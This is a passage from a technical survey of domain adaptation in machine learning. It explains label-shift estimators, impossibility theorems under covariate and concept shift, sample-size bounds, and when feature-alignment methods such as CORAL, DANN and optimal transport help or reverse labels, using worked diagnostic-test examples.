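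With good calibration, however, EM is usually more accurate than the confusion matrix method. Saerens and colleagues trained a network on artificial data with 20 inputs and equally common classes, then tested it where one class made up 10 per cent. EM estimated that share as 14.7 per cent and the confusion matrix method gave 18.1. The correction generally improved classification too. Garg and colleagues found that the mean squared error of EM's weights could be 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. They traced this to information lost in the usual confusion matrix, which records only the most likely class and so treats a prediction made with 51 per cent confidence like one made with 99 per cent. When they gave EM the same coarse information, its advantage disappeared. In the diagnostic example the two methods agree exactly, because a result that is either positive or negative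 has no finer detail to lose.

### Estimators from 2026

Recent work has tried to relax the need for calibration and to measure uncertainty. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) first count the predicted classes of the target cases about which the classifier is most confident. They then go through the remaining cases in order of confidence, correct each one using the counts so far, and add its most likely class to the counts. A final pass corrects all the cases. Because only the top class of each case matters, the method can tolerate probabilities that are somewhat wrong. They report that it consistently beat EM on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

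Those are tasks in which nearly every image has one clear label, and the method assumes an accurate classifier that is confident about most cases. It would fail with the diagnostic test because the most confident predictions are the negative results, which all count as healthy, so the estimated prevalence starts at zero. The correction then multiplies every patient's probability of illness by zero, so the final estimate is 0 per cent. For problems with real uncertainty, EM or the confusion matrix is safer.

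In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) study small samples, where a single estimate of the weights can mislead. They looked at prediction sets, lists of labels that should contain the right one 90 per cent of the time. The sets contained the right label noticeably less often when they had 100 examples from each domain and treated the estimated weights as exact. Their method puts a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted share, then keeps all non-negative weights compatible with some choice of values inside those intervals. It finds the smallest and largest possible weight for each class by linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints.

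The resulting intervals are valid for any sample size and never wider than those from an earlier method, which solved the equations directly with intervals in place of numbers. They can still be wide. If the diagnostic example had 1,000 patients in each domain and every count matched its expected value, the 95 per cent interval for w(ill) would run from about 1.5 to 5.5, which corresponds to a prevalence of 15 to 55 per cent. An ordinary large-sample approximation gives roughly 24 to 36 per cent. Part of the width comes from treating the six numbers separately, though they are linked. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using those links would shrink the region, but the calculation would no longer be a linear program.

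### One set of data, several answers

None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that the shift is of another kind. An outbreak would suggest prior shift, while doctors starting to refer patients because of a positive result would suggest covariate shift. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that researchers face the same choice between prior and covariate shift in quantification, where the goal is to estimate the class proportions themselves.

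| If the shift is | Target prevalence | Ill among positives | Ill among negatives | Most likely state after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | 30% | 66% | 5% | Ill |
| Covariate shift | 14.5% | 33% | 1.4% | Healthy |
| Concept shift, unrestricted | 0 to 100% | Any | Any | Unknown |

Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can increase error. A clinic that assumes prior shift will classify every patient with a positive test as ill. If the assumption is right, the clinic misclassifies 17 per cent of patients, compared with 30 per cent for the source-only rule, which classifies everyone as healthy. If the shift is really a covariate shift, the clinic misclassifies 28.1 per cent, almost twice the 14.5 per cent of the source-only rule. The wrong assumption alone causes this negative transfer, since the method is otherwise applied correctly.

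If concept shift is unrestricted, knowing that 41 per cent of tests are positive puts no limit on the prevalence. A new drug might make healthy people test positive, so all the positives could be false alarms. Or the test might often miss a new strain, so most of the people who test negative could be ill as well. Testing more patients would make the 41 per cent figure more precise, but the prevalence could still be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation prove more general results of this kind.

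## Why concept shift cannot be corrected from unlabelled data alone

Suppose a learner has labelled source data and any number of unlabelled target inputs. Two possible targets, A and B, have the same input distribution p_t(x), but the right label for an input is g(x), which is either 0 or 1, in A and 1 − g(x) in B. The source examples and the target inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so the learner cannot tell from this data whether the target is A or B.

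Whatever classifier h the learner produces, its label for any target input is right in one of the two targets and wrong in the other. Therefore

R_A(h) + R_B(h) = 1.

Because B reverses A's labels, a method with 5 per cent error in A has 95 per cent error in B. Random guessing gives 50 per cent in each, and no method does better than 50 per cent in both. More data would not help, because larger samples only give more precise estimates of distributions that A and B share. The same holds when labels are uncertain and B swaps the probabilities of the two classes. With k classes, rotating the labels gives k targets, and any classifier's accuracies across them add up to 1.

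This applies to every method that sees no target labels, whether it reweights examples, aligns the domains or trains on its own predictions. It also limits how safe adaptation can be. When an adapted classifier and the source-only model disagree about an input, one is right, and which one depends on whether the target is A or B. If adaptation lowers the error by 10 percentage points in A, it raises the error by 10 points in B. Methods that estimate target accuracy without target labels have the same problem. An estimate of 90 per cent that is correct in A is 80 points too high in B.

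Adaptation can still work, but only if some assumption rules out one of the two targets. The learner cannot test that assumption with the data it has.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which assumptions are enough. They considered three, for a learner that wants to do about as well as the best classifier in some class H:

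- The input distributions are similar. The measure of this is d, the largest value of |P_t(h ≠ h′) − P_s(h ≠ h′)| for any two classifiers h and h′ in H, where P(h ≠ h′) is the share of inputs on which they disagree.
- One classifier in H is good on both domains, so that λ, the smallest possible value of R_s(h) + R_t(h), is small.
- The shift is a covariate shift.

Small d and small λ are together sufficient, even for a source-only model. If h* is the classifier with the smallest combined error, then

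R_t(h) ≤ R_t(h*) + P_t(h ≠ h*)
≤ R_t(h*) + P_s(h ≠ h*) + d
≤ R_t(h*) + R_s(h*) + R_s(h) + d
= R_s(h) + λ + d.

The first step holds because h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. The second holds because target disagreement exceeds source disagreement by at most d. The third holds because when two classifiers disagree, at least one must be wrong. The learner can estimate R_s(h) and d from its data, but λ depends on target labels. In the example of targets A and B, if R_s(h) and d are small, λ must be large for at least one of them.

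Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions. An example shows why small d and covariate shift are not enough. Suppose 2,000 points along a line alternate between the source and the target, and all source points have the label 0. H consists of threshold classifiers, which assign 1 to everything left of some point and 0 to everything right of it. Two thresholds disagree only on the interval between them, and any interval contains almost equal shares of the source and target points, so d is 0.001.

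The target labels could be all 0 or all 1. Both cases satisfy the covariate shift assumption, because no input occurs in both domains, so none has changed its label. The source-only model is perfect in one case and always wrong in the other, although the learner's data are the same in both. When the model is wrong, λ is close to 1, because no threshold can fit labels that alternate from point to point.

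The theorem built on this construction is that, for every learner and every sample size, there is a labelling for which the target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. It holds for any class H whose VC dimension (the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way) is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

A similar construction shows that small λ and covariate shift are not enough. Source inputs lie between 0 and 1, with label 1 up to 0.85, label 0 from 0.85 to 0.95, and label 1 again above 0.95. All target inputs lie above 0.95, where source and target again occupy alternate points. If the target labels are all 1, a threshold at 1 is perfect on the target and wrong on 10 per cent of the source. If they are all 0, a threshold at 0.85 is perfect on the target and wrong on 5 per cent of the source. In either case one of the thresholds does well on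 both domains, but the learner cannot tell which one without target labels.

Ben-David and colleagues concluded that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting. Their theorems allow source and target to share no inputs, whereas reweighting requires the source to cover the target, so their conclusion is consistent with the success of reweighting under covariate shift. Even formal coverage may not be enough. Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples still work if every point has a tiny probability in both domains. The weighting identity is then exact, but a sample of realistic size will almost never contain the source examples that matter.

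### Identical data, opposite effects of reweighting

A variant of the last example has no alternating points. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the same labels as before, and target inputs from 0.95 to 1. The best threshold for the source is 0.85, so the source-only model gives every target input the label 0. Reweighting gives zero weight to source examples below 0.95. The remaining examples have label 1, so the threshold moves to 1 and every target input gets the label 1.

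Reweighting reduces the target error from 100 per cent to 0 if the target labels are all 1, but raises it from 0 to 100 per cent if they are all 0. In both cases, the distance d is the same and λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues present this as evidence that reweighting "cannot be trusted".

The two cases are different kinds of shift, however. When the target labels are 1, they match the source labels for the same inputs, so this is covariate shift and reweighting is the right correction. When they are 0, inputs that had label 1 in the source now have label 0, which is concept shift. The source-only model succeeds there by luck, because the source inputs its threshold misclassified are the ones whose labels changed. The example shows that a user cannot tell from unlabelled data whether to reweight, but it is not evidence against reweighting under covariate shift.

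### Sample sizes under strong assumptions

Even under covariate shift with good overlap between the domains, a learner may need an impractical amount of data. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved this under assumptions that look very generous, which Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) set out in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*. Every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target, and the distance d is zero. The class H has only two classifiers, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. One of them is perfect on the target, so a single target label would be enough to identify it.

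Without target labels, suppose the learner must achieve an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε + δ < 1/2. No algorithm can guarantee this with fewer than

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

examples, counting source examples and target inputs together, where |X| is the number of possible inputs.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. The source is uniform over all possible inputs, half labelled 0 and half labelled 1 in no particular pattern, and the target is uniform over one of these halves. The learner can tell which half only if a target input also appears among the labelled source examples. With s source examples and t target inputs, the expected number of matches is st/|X|, so the learner needs about √|X| of each to expect one match. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, with ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is almost 900 trillion examples.

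This case ignores the fact that similar images usually have the same label. Ben-David and Urner also considered labels that cannot change too quickly from one input to the next. For inputs with p features between 0 and 1, and a limit L on the rate of change, the bound becomes √((L + 1)^p · (1 − 2(ε + δ))). With L = 3 and the same ε and δ, this is about 800,000 examples for 20 features and 850 billion for 40. These are worst-case figures, and real problems may have more structure that a learner can use.

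Most of the examples can be unlabelled, however. In the simple case, the number of matches depends on the product st, so a few labels are enough if there are very many target inputs. Ben-David and Urner's algorithm divides the input space into small boxes, discards source examples from boxes that contain no target inputs, and fits the best classifier in H to the rest. If H contains a classifier that separates the target classes perfectly with some margin, the number of labels needed depends on the VC dimension of H rather than on the size of the input space. The number of unlabelled inputs needed still grows with the number of boxes.

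Whether target inputs are useful also depends on what the learner already knows. In the slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) considers a learner that knows a class containing a perfect classifier for the source. If every input is at least C times as likely in the source as in the target, then a classifier h with source error R_s(h) has target error R_t(h) ≤ R_s(h)/C. With C = 1/2, a source error of 1 per cent guarantees a target error of at most 2 per cent, and the learner needs no target data. If the learner instead knows only that a class contains a perfect classifier for the target, unlabelled target inputs provably help.

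Unlabelled target inputs can also be indispensable when the classifier must be of a simple type. Redko and colleagues describe a case with three inputs on a line, labelled 1, 0 and 1 and equally common in the source. No linear classifier labels all three correctly. If the target contains only the middle input and one of the outer ones, a linear classifier can label both correctly, but the learner has to know which outer input occurs to choose it. The learner can find this out from a few target inputs, but not from source data alone.

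### Where the source has no inputs

In the example with alternating points, every source input has label 0 and every target input may have label 1. This satisfies the definition of covariate shift, but the data are equally consistent with a concept shift in which the label changed from 0 to 1. The conditional p_s(y|x) equals p_s(x,y)/p_s(x), which is 0/0 wherever the source has no inputs, so it is undefined whether p(y|x) has changed there.

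Many theorists avoid the difficulty by assuming that the same labelling function f applies to all possible inputs, which makes every shift a covariate shift by definition. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) make this assumption in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, and note that even unlimited source data determine f only on the support of the source.

If the source and target domains only partly overlap, the target error is known only within a range. Suppose 80 per cent of target inputs lie inside the source's support and the shift there is a covariate shift. If reweighting shows that mistakes on these inputs make up 6 per cent of all target cases, the total error could be from 6 to 26 per cent, depending on the labels of the other inputs. The range is the same whether the shift on those other inputs is called covariate or concept shift.

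The edge of the support is also hard to locate in practice. Two samples of photographs almost never share a photograph, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that any labels on the two samples are then consistent with covariate shift. A learner can compare the domains only by assuming that similar inputs have similar labels.

### Adding target labels

If labels are certain, one target label is enough to tell target A from target B. Usually there are more candidate targets, and they differ less. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) calculated how many labels a learner needs to choose between models already trained on source data. In their example of skin cancer in two patient populations, one model uses only causes of the disease, and another adds a symptom whose relationship to the disease may differ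 between the populations.

A learner needs on the order of log(M)/Δ target labels to choose the best of M candidate linear regression models, where Δ is the gap in target error between the best candidate and the next best. This assumes plentiful source data and a limited shift in the inputs. With fewer than about 1/Δ target labels, no algorithm can choose reliably, even with unlimited source data. Simple cross-validation may need about 1/Δ², so with a gap of 0.01 it could need about 100 times as many labels. Large changes in the causal relationships make the task easier, because they widen the gap between good and bad candidates.

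### Adding source domains

Several labelled source domains can show how the relation between inputs and labels tends to vary. For example, each laboratory's blood-test machine might add its own constant error. In one laboratory, healthy patients have readings around 3 and ill patients around 5. In a new laboratory, the unlabelled readings cluster around 5 and 7. A reading of 5 now means "healthy", which is concept shift, but the learner can infer this without new labels if both clusters always shifted by the same amount between the earlier laboratories. With only one source laboratory, it would have no evidence against other explanations, such as a machine that reverses the scale.

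Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, prove a much more general result. In their model, hidden variables generate the input x through an unknown, invertible function that is the same in every domain. The hidden variables and the label form a causal network. Its links are the same everywhere, but the mechanism behind each link may change. To predict the label, the learner needs its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects:

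p_t(y|x) ∝ p_t(effects | y, other causes) · p_t(y | causes).

Both factors can differ from the source, so the result covers concept shift as well as covariate and prior shift. Differences between the source domains allow the learner to separate the three groups of hidden variables. The learner then looks for a version of the changing mechanisms that reproduces the target inputs. Ng and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if the effects depend on the label through a small number of changing parameters and there are enough source domains to learn how these parameters vary. The distributions of effects in different classes must also be linearly independent, so that different changes cannot produce the same target inputs.

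Separating the groups requires at least 2n + m + 1 sufficiently different domains, where n is the number of hidden variables and m is the number of linked pairs among them. Ten hidden variables would therefore require more than 20 domains. Ng and colleagues tested their method on two image benchmarks with four domains each, which is enough for only one hidden variable. The method was more accurate on average than earlier methods, but this result does not test the theorem.

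The independence condition also rules out changes that have no effect on the inputs. For example, when doctors adopt a wider definition of flu, the change cannot be detected from the target inputs, however many source domains there are. More domains do not automatically help, either. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) argues that no algorithm can guarantee faster learning merely because the total amount of data across tasks grows.

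### Restricting how the labels may change

Prior shift also changes p(y|x), but it is correctable because one weight per class describes the whole change. Other restrictions on the change can also make it correctable. The next section discusses one of them, the assumption that a mapping of the inputs can undo the change.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) considers a source that lacks one combination of class and background, such as positive cases with a certain background. The learner can see the background of each target input but not its class. The problem can be solved if some region of inputs contains negative cases with that background but no positive ones. Suppose the region contains 20 per cent of these negatives in both domains, and 12 per cent of all target inputs with that background. Then 60 per cent of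 all target inputs with that background must be negative. Subtracting the known distribution of the negatives, weighted by that share, leaves the distribution of the missing positives.

A weaker restriction gives a range instead of a single answer. If the probability of a label at any input can change by at most κ, an error estimate that assumes covariate shift is wrong by at most κ. In the diagnostic-test example, a limit of 5 percentage points narrows the possible target prevalence from 0–100 per cent to about 12–19 per cent.

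Dong and colleagues express such knowledge as a probability distribution over combinations of source, target and labelling rule. The best learner then gives each input the most probable label given the data. If targets A and B are equally probable, its expected error is still 50 per cent, but if B has a probability of 10 per cent, the learner can predict A's labels with an expected error of 10 per cent.

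In one of their examples, this kind of knowledge solves the problem even though source and target share no inputs. The source inputs lie on a vertical line segment, and the target inputs lie on a parallel segment at an unknown height. The learner knows that the class boundary is a straight line through the centres of both segments. The source labels show which side of the boundary is which class, and the unlabelled target inputs show the height of the target segment's centre, so the learner can label every target input correctly.

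Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot state their prior knowledge so precisely, and a wrong assumption can be harmful. Kostin and colleagues note that methods built on structural assumptions have shown "label flipping" when those assumptions failed.

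## What aligning the two domains does under each kind of shift

Most alignment methods choose the representation z = g(x) and the classifier h by minimising some version of

R_s(h∘g) + a · D(p_s(z), p_t(z)),

where h∘g means applying g and then h, D measures how far apart the two distributions of z are, and a sets how much that distance counts. The formula contains no target labels. The method relies instead on the assumption that when the distributions match, the labels match too.

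### Four ways to align

Correlation alignment (CORAL) matches the correlations between features. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the example of a target made up of Western films, where most people wear hats, so the features "head" and "hat" occur together more often than in the source. The method has three steps:

1. Rescale every feature in each domain to mean 0 and variance 1.
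2. Multiply the source features by C_s^(−1/2), where C_s is their covariance matrix. This removes the correlations between them.
3. Multiply the result by C_t^(1/2), which gives the source features the target's correlations.

CORAL transforms the source examples so that their covariance matches the target's, then trains an ordinary classifier on them with their original labels. Suppose the features "head" and "hat" have unit variance in both domains, and are uncorrelated in the source but have a correlation of 0.8 in the target. Whitening the source features then changes nothing, and recoloring them with the target covariance replaces each feature with 0.89 of itself plus 0.45 of the other. Adding any rotation or reflection between these two steps would match the covariances equally well. CORAL adds none, so it in effect assumes that the true change involved none.

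Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two domains' average kernel features Φ, as in kernel mean matching:

‖ (1/n) Σ Φ(z_i) − (1/m) Σ Φ(z'_j) ‖².

With a suitable kernel, the kernel discrepancy between two distributions is zero only if they are equal. Alignment reduces this discrepancy by changing the features z instead of reweighting the source examples. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) does this in an eight-layer image network. It freezes the first three layers, whose features are general, fine-tunes the next two, and penalises the discrepancy in the last three, which are the most specific to the source task.

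Adversarial training uses a second classifier to measure the distance. In the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, a feature extractor computes z, a label predictor predicts y from z, and a domain classifier predicts from z whether an example comes from the source or the target. The two classifiers learn in the usual way, each reducing its own loss. The parameters θ of the feature extractor follow the rule

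θ ← θ − μ (∂L_label/∂θ − a · ∂L_domain/∂θ),

where μ is the step size. The minus sign inside the brackets pushes the features towards values that make the domain classifier fail. Ganin and colleagues implement it with a "gradient reversal layer", which leaves values unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. If the domain classifier has an error rate of ε, then 2(1 − 2ε) estimates the divergence between the domains. It is 2 when the classifier is always right and 0 when it does no better than guessing.

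Optimal transport looks for the cheapest way to move the source points onto the target points. Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, compute a plan γ, in which γ_ij is the amount of mass that source point i sends to target point j. The plan minimises

Σ γ_ij ‖x_i − x'_j‖²,

subject to every source point sending all its mass and every target point receiving its full share. Each source example then moves to the average of its destinations and takes its label along.

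The two laboratories from the previous section illustrate this. In the first, healthy patients have blood readings around 3 and ill patients around 5. In the second, the unlabelled readings cluster around 5 and 7. Suppose all clusters are equally large. Moving every reading up by 2 gives an average squared distance of 4, while leaving the 5s in place and moving the 3s to 7 gives 8. The plan with the smallest average squared distance is therefore the upward shift, which is right if the second laboratory's machine adds a constant error and wrong if it reverses the scale.

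### The bound behind alignment

The theoretical case for alignment comes from the inequality that the previous section derived, R_t(h) ≤ R_s(h) + d + λ. Applied to a representation, it becomes

R_t(h∘g) ≤ R_s(h∘g) + d_g + λ_g.

Training on source labels reduces the first term, and alignment reduces the second, the divergence between the domains. The third, λ_g, is the smallest combined error on both domains that any classifier in the class can achieve using z alone. Computing it requires target labels, so the training objective cannot include it.

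λ_g would be constant if g were fixed, but alignment changes g and may increase λ_g while reducing d_g. For example, a representation that maps every input to the same z matches the domains perfectly, but no classifier can use it to tell the inputs apart. Training normally avoids this representation because its source error is also high, so the more dangerous representations are those that increase λ_g while keeping the source error low.

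Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a version of the bound whose third term is easier to interpret. If f_s and f_t are the functions that give the probability of label 1 in the two domains, the term is

min( E_s|f_s − f_t|, E_t|f_s − f_t| ),

the average amount by which p(y|x) differs. Liu, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a review of the field, call this term negligible, which leaves only the two that training can reduce. Covariate shift does make it zero for the raw inputs. To be zero for the representation, p(y|z) must stay the same as well, and alignment does nothing to ensure that.

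### A perfect alignment that reverses the labels

Zhao and colleagues give a simple example of how badly this can go. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is correct on both domains, so λ is 0 for any hypothesis class that contains this rule.

Now let g add 1 to every input up to 0 and subtract 1 from every input above 0. Source and target are then both uniform between 0 and 1, so the alignment is perfect. But label 1 belongs to z above 1/2 in the source and to z below 1/2 in the target. As with targets A and B in the previous section, this means that

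R_s(h∘g) + R_t(h∘g) = 1

for every h, and λ_g has risen from 0 to 1. A classifier with no source error gets every target input wrong. A source-only model that simply labels everything above −1/2 as 1 would have got half of them right.

This counts as covariate shift under the convention that a single labelling function covers both domains, and alignment has turned it into concept shift. The original problem was solvable only in the sense that a good common rule exists. The source contains no inputs between 1 and 2, so its labels cannot show that the interval ends at 3/2, and reweighting would not help either.

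There is also a harmless alignment. If g adds 1 to source inputs and maps a target input x to 2 − x, both domains are again uniform between 0 and 1, but now label 1 belongs to z above 1/2 in both, so one classifier is perfect on both. The source error and the divergence are zero for either choice of g, so the training objective does not distinguish between them. Some methods do, but here they favor the wrong one. The alignment that reverses the labels corresponds to moving every source input up by 2, at an average squared distance of 4, while the harmless one corresponds to a reflection, at an average of 4.33. Optimal transport minimizes this distance and therefore produces the alignment that reverses the labels. CORAL does too, because it never reflects the data.

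Alignment can also do harm under covariate shift when the domains overlap fully. In the diagnostic example, 27 per cent of tests are positive in the source and 41 per cent in the target. If the test result is the only input, a representation z can have the same distribution in both domains only if it is the same for positive and negative tests. The probability of illness given z is then the prevalence, 10 per cent in the source and 14.5 per cent in the target, so the covariate shift in x has become a concept shift in z. The clinic's error rate stays at 14.5 per cent, since the best rule already classified everyone as healthy, but the clinic can no longer distinguish patients with a 33 per cent risk from patients with a 1.4 per cent risk.

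### The limit under prior shift

When class proportions change, every perfect alignment causes errors. Let π_s and π_t be the shares of ill patients in the source and target. After perfect alignment, z has the same distribution in both domains, so any classifier labels the same share q of patients as ill in both. A classifier that labels a share q as ill when the true share is π must be wrong about at least |q − π| of patients. Therefore

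R_s + R_t ≥ |q − π_s| + |q − π_t| ≥ |π_s − π_t|.

If half of the source patients and 90 per cent of the target patients are ill, a classifier's source and target errors on perfectly aligned features add up to at least 0.4. With more than two classes, the lower bound is half the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proves the two-class case for a classifier with no source error. The classifier's target error must be at least |π_s − π_t|, where π_s and π_t are the proportions of one class in the source and target.

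In the blood-reading example, suppose the readings within each cluster vary a little. On a single feature, optimal transport preserves the order of the patients, so it matches each percentile of the source to the same percentile of the target. The healthy patients are the lowest 50 per cent of the source but only the lowest 10 per cent of the target, so healthy source patients between the 10th and 50th percentiles land on the readings of ill target patients. A classifier that fits the moved source examples perfectly therefore classifies the lower half of the target as healthy and is wrong about 40 per cent of all target patients.

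The limit applies to the sum of the source and target errors, so in principle all the errors could fall in the source. A classifier with its boundary at the 10th percentile would misclassify 40 per cent of the source and none of the target. But training minimises error on the source, which pushes the errors into the target. Wu and colleagues tested DANN on simulated data with exactly these proportions. Its target accuracy was 59.1 per cent, just below the limit of 60 per cent for a model with no source error, while the source-only model reached 89.4 per cent.

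Zhao and colleagues had derived an earlier limit from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. With JS(y) and JS(z) for the divergences between the two domains' distributions of y and z, it is

R_s + R_t ≥ ½ (√JS(y) − √JS(z))²,

provided that JS(y) is at least as large as JS(z). Under perfect alignment JS(z) is zero, and the limit becomes half of JS(y).

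| Share of ill patients, source and target | Limit from class proportions | Jensen-Shannon limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 50% and 75% | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 50% and 90% | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 50% and 100% | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Under perfect alignment, the simple limit is always at least twice as large as the one from Zhao and colleagues, and for small shifts it is many times as large. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is not the tightest possible. In the interval example, both classes are equally common in both domains, and both limits are 0 although the errors add up to 1. The simple limit is 0 because it depends only on changes in class proportions.

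Both limits still apply if the learner uses a separate transformation for each domain, as CORAL and optimal transport do, but they weaken if the alignment is imperfect. If the share of patients the classifier labels as ill differs by δ between the domains, the simple limit drops to |π_s − π_t| − δ. Weak alignment may therefore help more than strong alignment. This is consistent with the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, in which DANN's accuracy on digit images first rose and then declined during training.

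### When the target is a distorted copy of the source

Alignment works best when the target consists of the same kinds of cases as the source, recorded differently. Courty and colleagues assume that an unknown transformation T, such as a change of sensor or lighting, turns source inputs into target inputs and preserves the labels:

p_s(y|x) = p_t(y|T(x)).

This is usually concept shift in the raw inputs, as with the blood readings. But if the learner can find T, it can remove the concept shift by moving the source examples into the target's coordinates.

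Courty and colleagues prove that optimal transport finds T exactly in one case. The target points must be T(x_i) = Ax_i + b for the same points x_i that make up the source, all of them distinct and equally weighted, and the matrix A must be symmetric and positive definite. Such a matrix stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular directions without rotating or reflecting it. The reason is short. Suppose a plan sends each x_i to the image of some other point x_σ(i) instead of its own. Its total squared distance exceeds that of the correct plan by

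Σ (x_i − x_σ(i))ᵀ A (x_i − x_σ(i)),

which is positive whenever any point goes to the wrong place. Real source and target samples contain different cases, so in practice the recovery is only approximate.

This theorem does not cover rotations. Courty and colleagues tested them on a standard toy problem in which the source is two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, and the target is a rotated copy. At 30 degrees, the error was 24 per cent without adaptation, 6.5 per cent with plain optimal transport, and 0 with a version that uses the source labels to guide the transport. At 50 degrees, the three errors were 40, 21 and 20 per cent. In Ganin and colleagues' test on the same problem, with a rotation of 35 degrees, DANN classified every point correctly and an ordinary network did not. *Geometric Domain Adaptation via Optimal Transport for Linear Regression in R^2* (2026) proves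 that rotations in the plane can be recovered exactly under certain conditions if the learner also has a few target labels.

With a rotation of 90 degrees, optimal transport was wrong about half the time. Courty and colleagues explain that rotating 90 degrees in the other direction and swapping the labels would have produced a similar cloud of points.

The same ambiguity appears with a single feature and a transformation T(x) = ax + b. In the laboratory example with equally large clusters, the source readings have a mean of 4 and the target readings have a mean of 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. Two transformations fit, x + 2 and 10 − x, and the second describes the machine that reverses the scale.

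Unequal cluster sizes can identify the mapping only if the learner assumes that prevalence has not changed too much. Suppose 30 per cent of source patients are ill and 30 per cent of target readings lie near 7. The transformation x + 2 explains the data with no change in prevalence, but 10 − x explains them just as well if 70 per cent of target patients are ill. A mapping is therefore much harder to recover when there may also be a prior shift. Restricting the change in each class to moving and stretching can make both the mapping and the new prevalence recoverable, as the first section noted, but only if these changes cannot turn one class's shape into the other's, since either cluster could then be either class.

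### Shifts in features that the classifier can do without

Alignment can also help by discarding what has changed. Sun and colleagues distinguish methods that apply the same transformation to both domains, to find a space that "ignores" their differences, from methods that transform only one domain to "bridge" them.

Suppose a clinic takes two measurements of each patient, and half the patients are ill. Both measurements average +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones. Within each group, they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule for the source data classifies a patient as ill if the two measurements sum to more than 0. Then a new machine adds 4 to every second measurement.

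| Method | Error on the target |
|---|---|
| Source-only rule | 46% |
| Ignoring the second measurement | 16% |
| Bridging the domains by correcting the offset | 8% |

This is a strong concept shift. A patient with measurements of 0 and 2 has a 98 per cent chance of being ill in the source and a 2 per cent chance in the target. But the relation between the first measurement and the disease is the same in both domains, so a representation that keeps only that measurement has neither a covariate shift nor a concept shift. Dropping the second measurement loses some information, so bridging does better when the learner can identify the offset.

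But alignment may discard the wrong feature. Suppose one yes-or-no feature agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in both domains. Another agrees 95 per cent of the time in the source but only 50 per cent in the target, perhaps because the source hospital scanned most of its ill patients on one machine. The classes are equally common, so each feature alone has the same distribution in both domains, but their joint distribution differs because they agree with each other in 86 per cent of source cases and 50 per cent of target cases. An alignment method must therefore discard one of them. Keeping the first gives a source error of 10 per cent and keeping the second gives 5 per cent, so the training objective favours the second, whose target error is 50 per cent.

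### Does alignment fix covariate shift and not concept shift?

A common view is that alignment corrects covariate shift and leaves concept shift unchanged. The review by Liu and colleagues reflects this view, focusing on covariate shift as the most studied case and setting concept shift aside as uncommon in object recognition. Its example of concept shift is a tomato, which counts as a fruit in one country and a vegetable in another.

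Alignment cannot correct a concept shift like the tomato example, where only the definition of a label changes, because p(x) stays the same and the domains are already aligned. The new machine also causes a concept shift, but there alignment can reduce the error from 46 to 8 per cent. In the interval and diagnostic examples, alignment turns covariate shifts into concept shifts. Whether alignment helps depends on whether p(y|z) is the same in both domains and whether z retains enough information about the label. The kind of shift in the raw inputs does not determine either.

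The view that alignment corrects covariate shift is more defensible when the term is used loosely, as in deep learning, for changes such as the one from photographs to drawings. If a drawing is roughly a distorted copy of a photograph, as it may be, alignment can work well. The reason is that a mapping relates the two domains, not that p(y|x) is unchanged.

In *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows*, Ito, Tanji and colleagues (2026) classify quantum states, for example by whether they are entangled, from records of random measurements. Labels are available for states that are easy to simulate or control, but the states of interest are noisy and unlabelled. Ito and colleagues state that their setting allows concept shift as well as covariate shift. Their alignment method, a class-conditional version of DANN, outperformed source-only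 models on both of their tasks.

This need not contradict the common view, or the result that unrestricted concept shift cannot be corrected without target labels, as the simplest case in Ito and colleagues' paper shows. There, an ideal state determines the label, and the observed target state is the ideal state after an unknown distortion. The same observed state can then come from different ideal states in the two domains, so its label can differ. As in the blood-reading problem, a mapping can undo this concept shift if the distortion preserves the relevant information. No method can correct for noise strong enough to make states with different labels identical. Ito and colleagues also allow distortions that vary from state to state, for which no such argument is available. Their experiments on phases of matter combine noise with a change in which physical systems occur, so the improvement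 there does not show that alignment corrected the concept shift in particular.

### Aligning class by class

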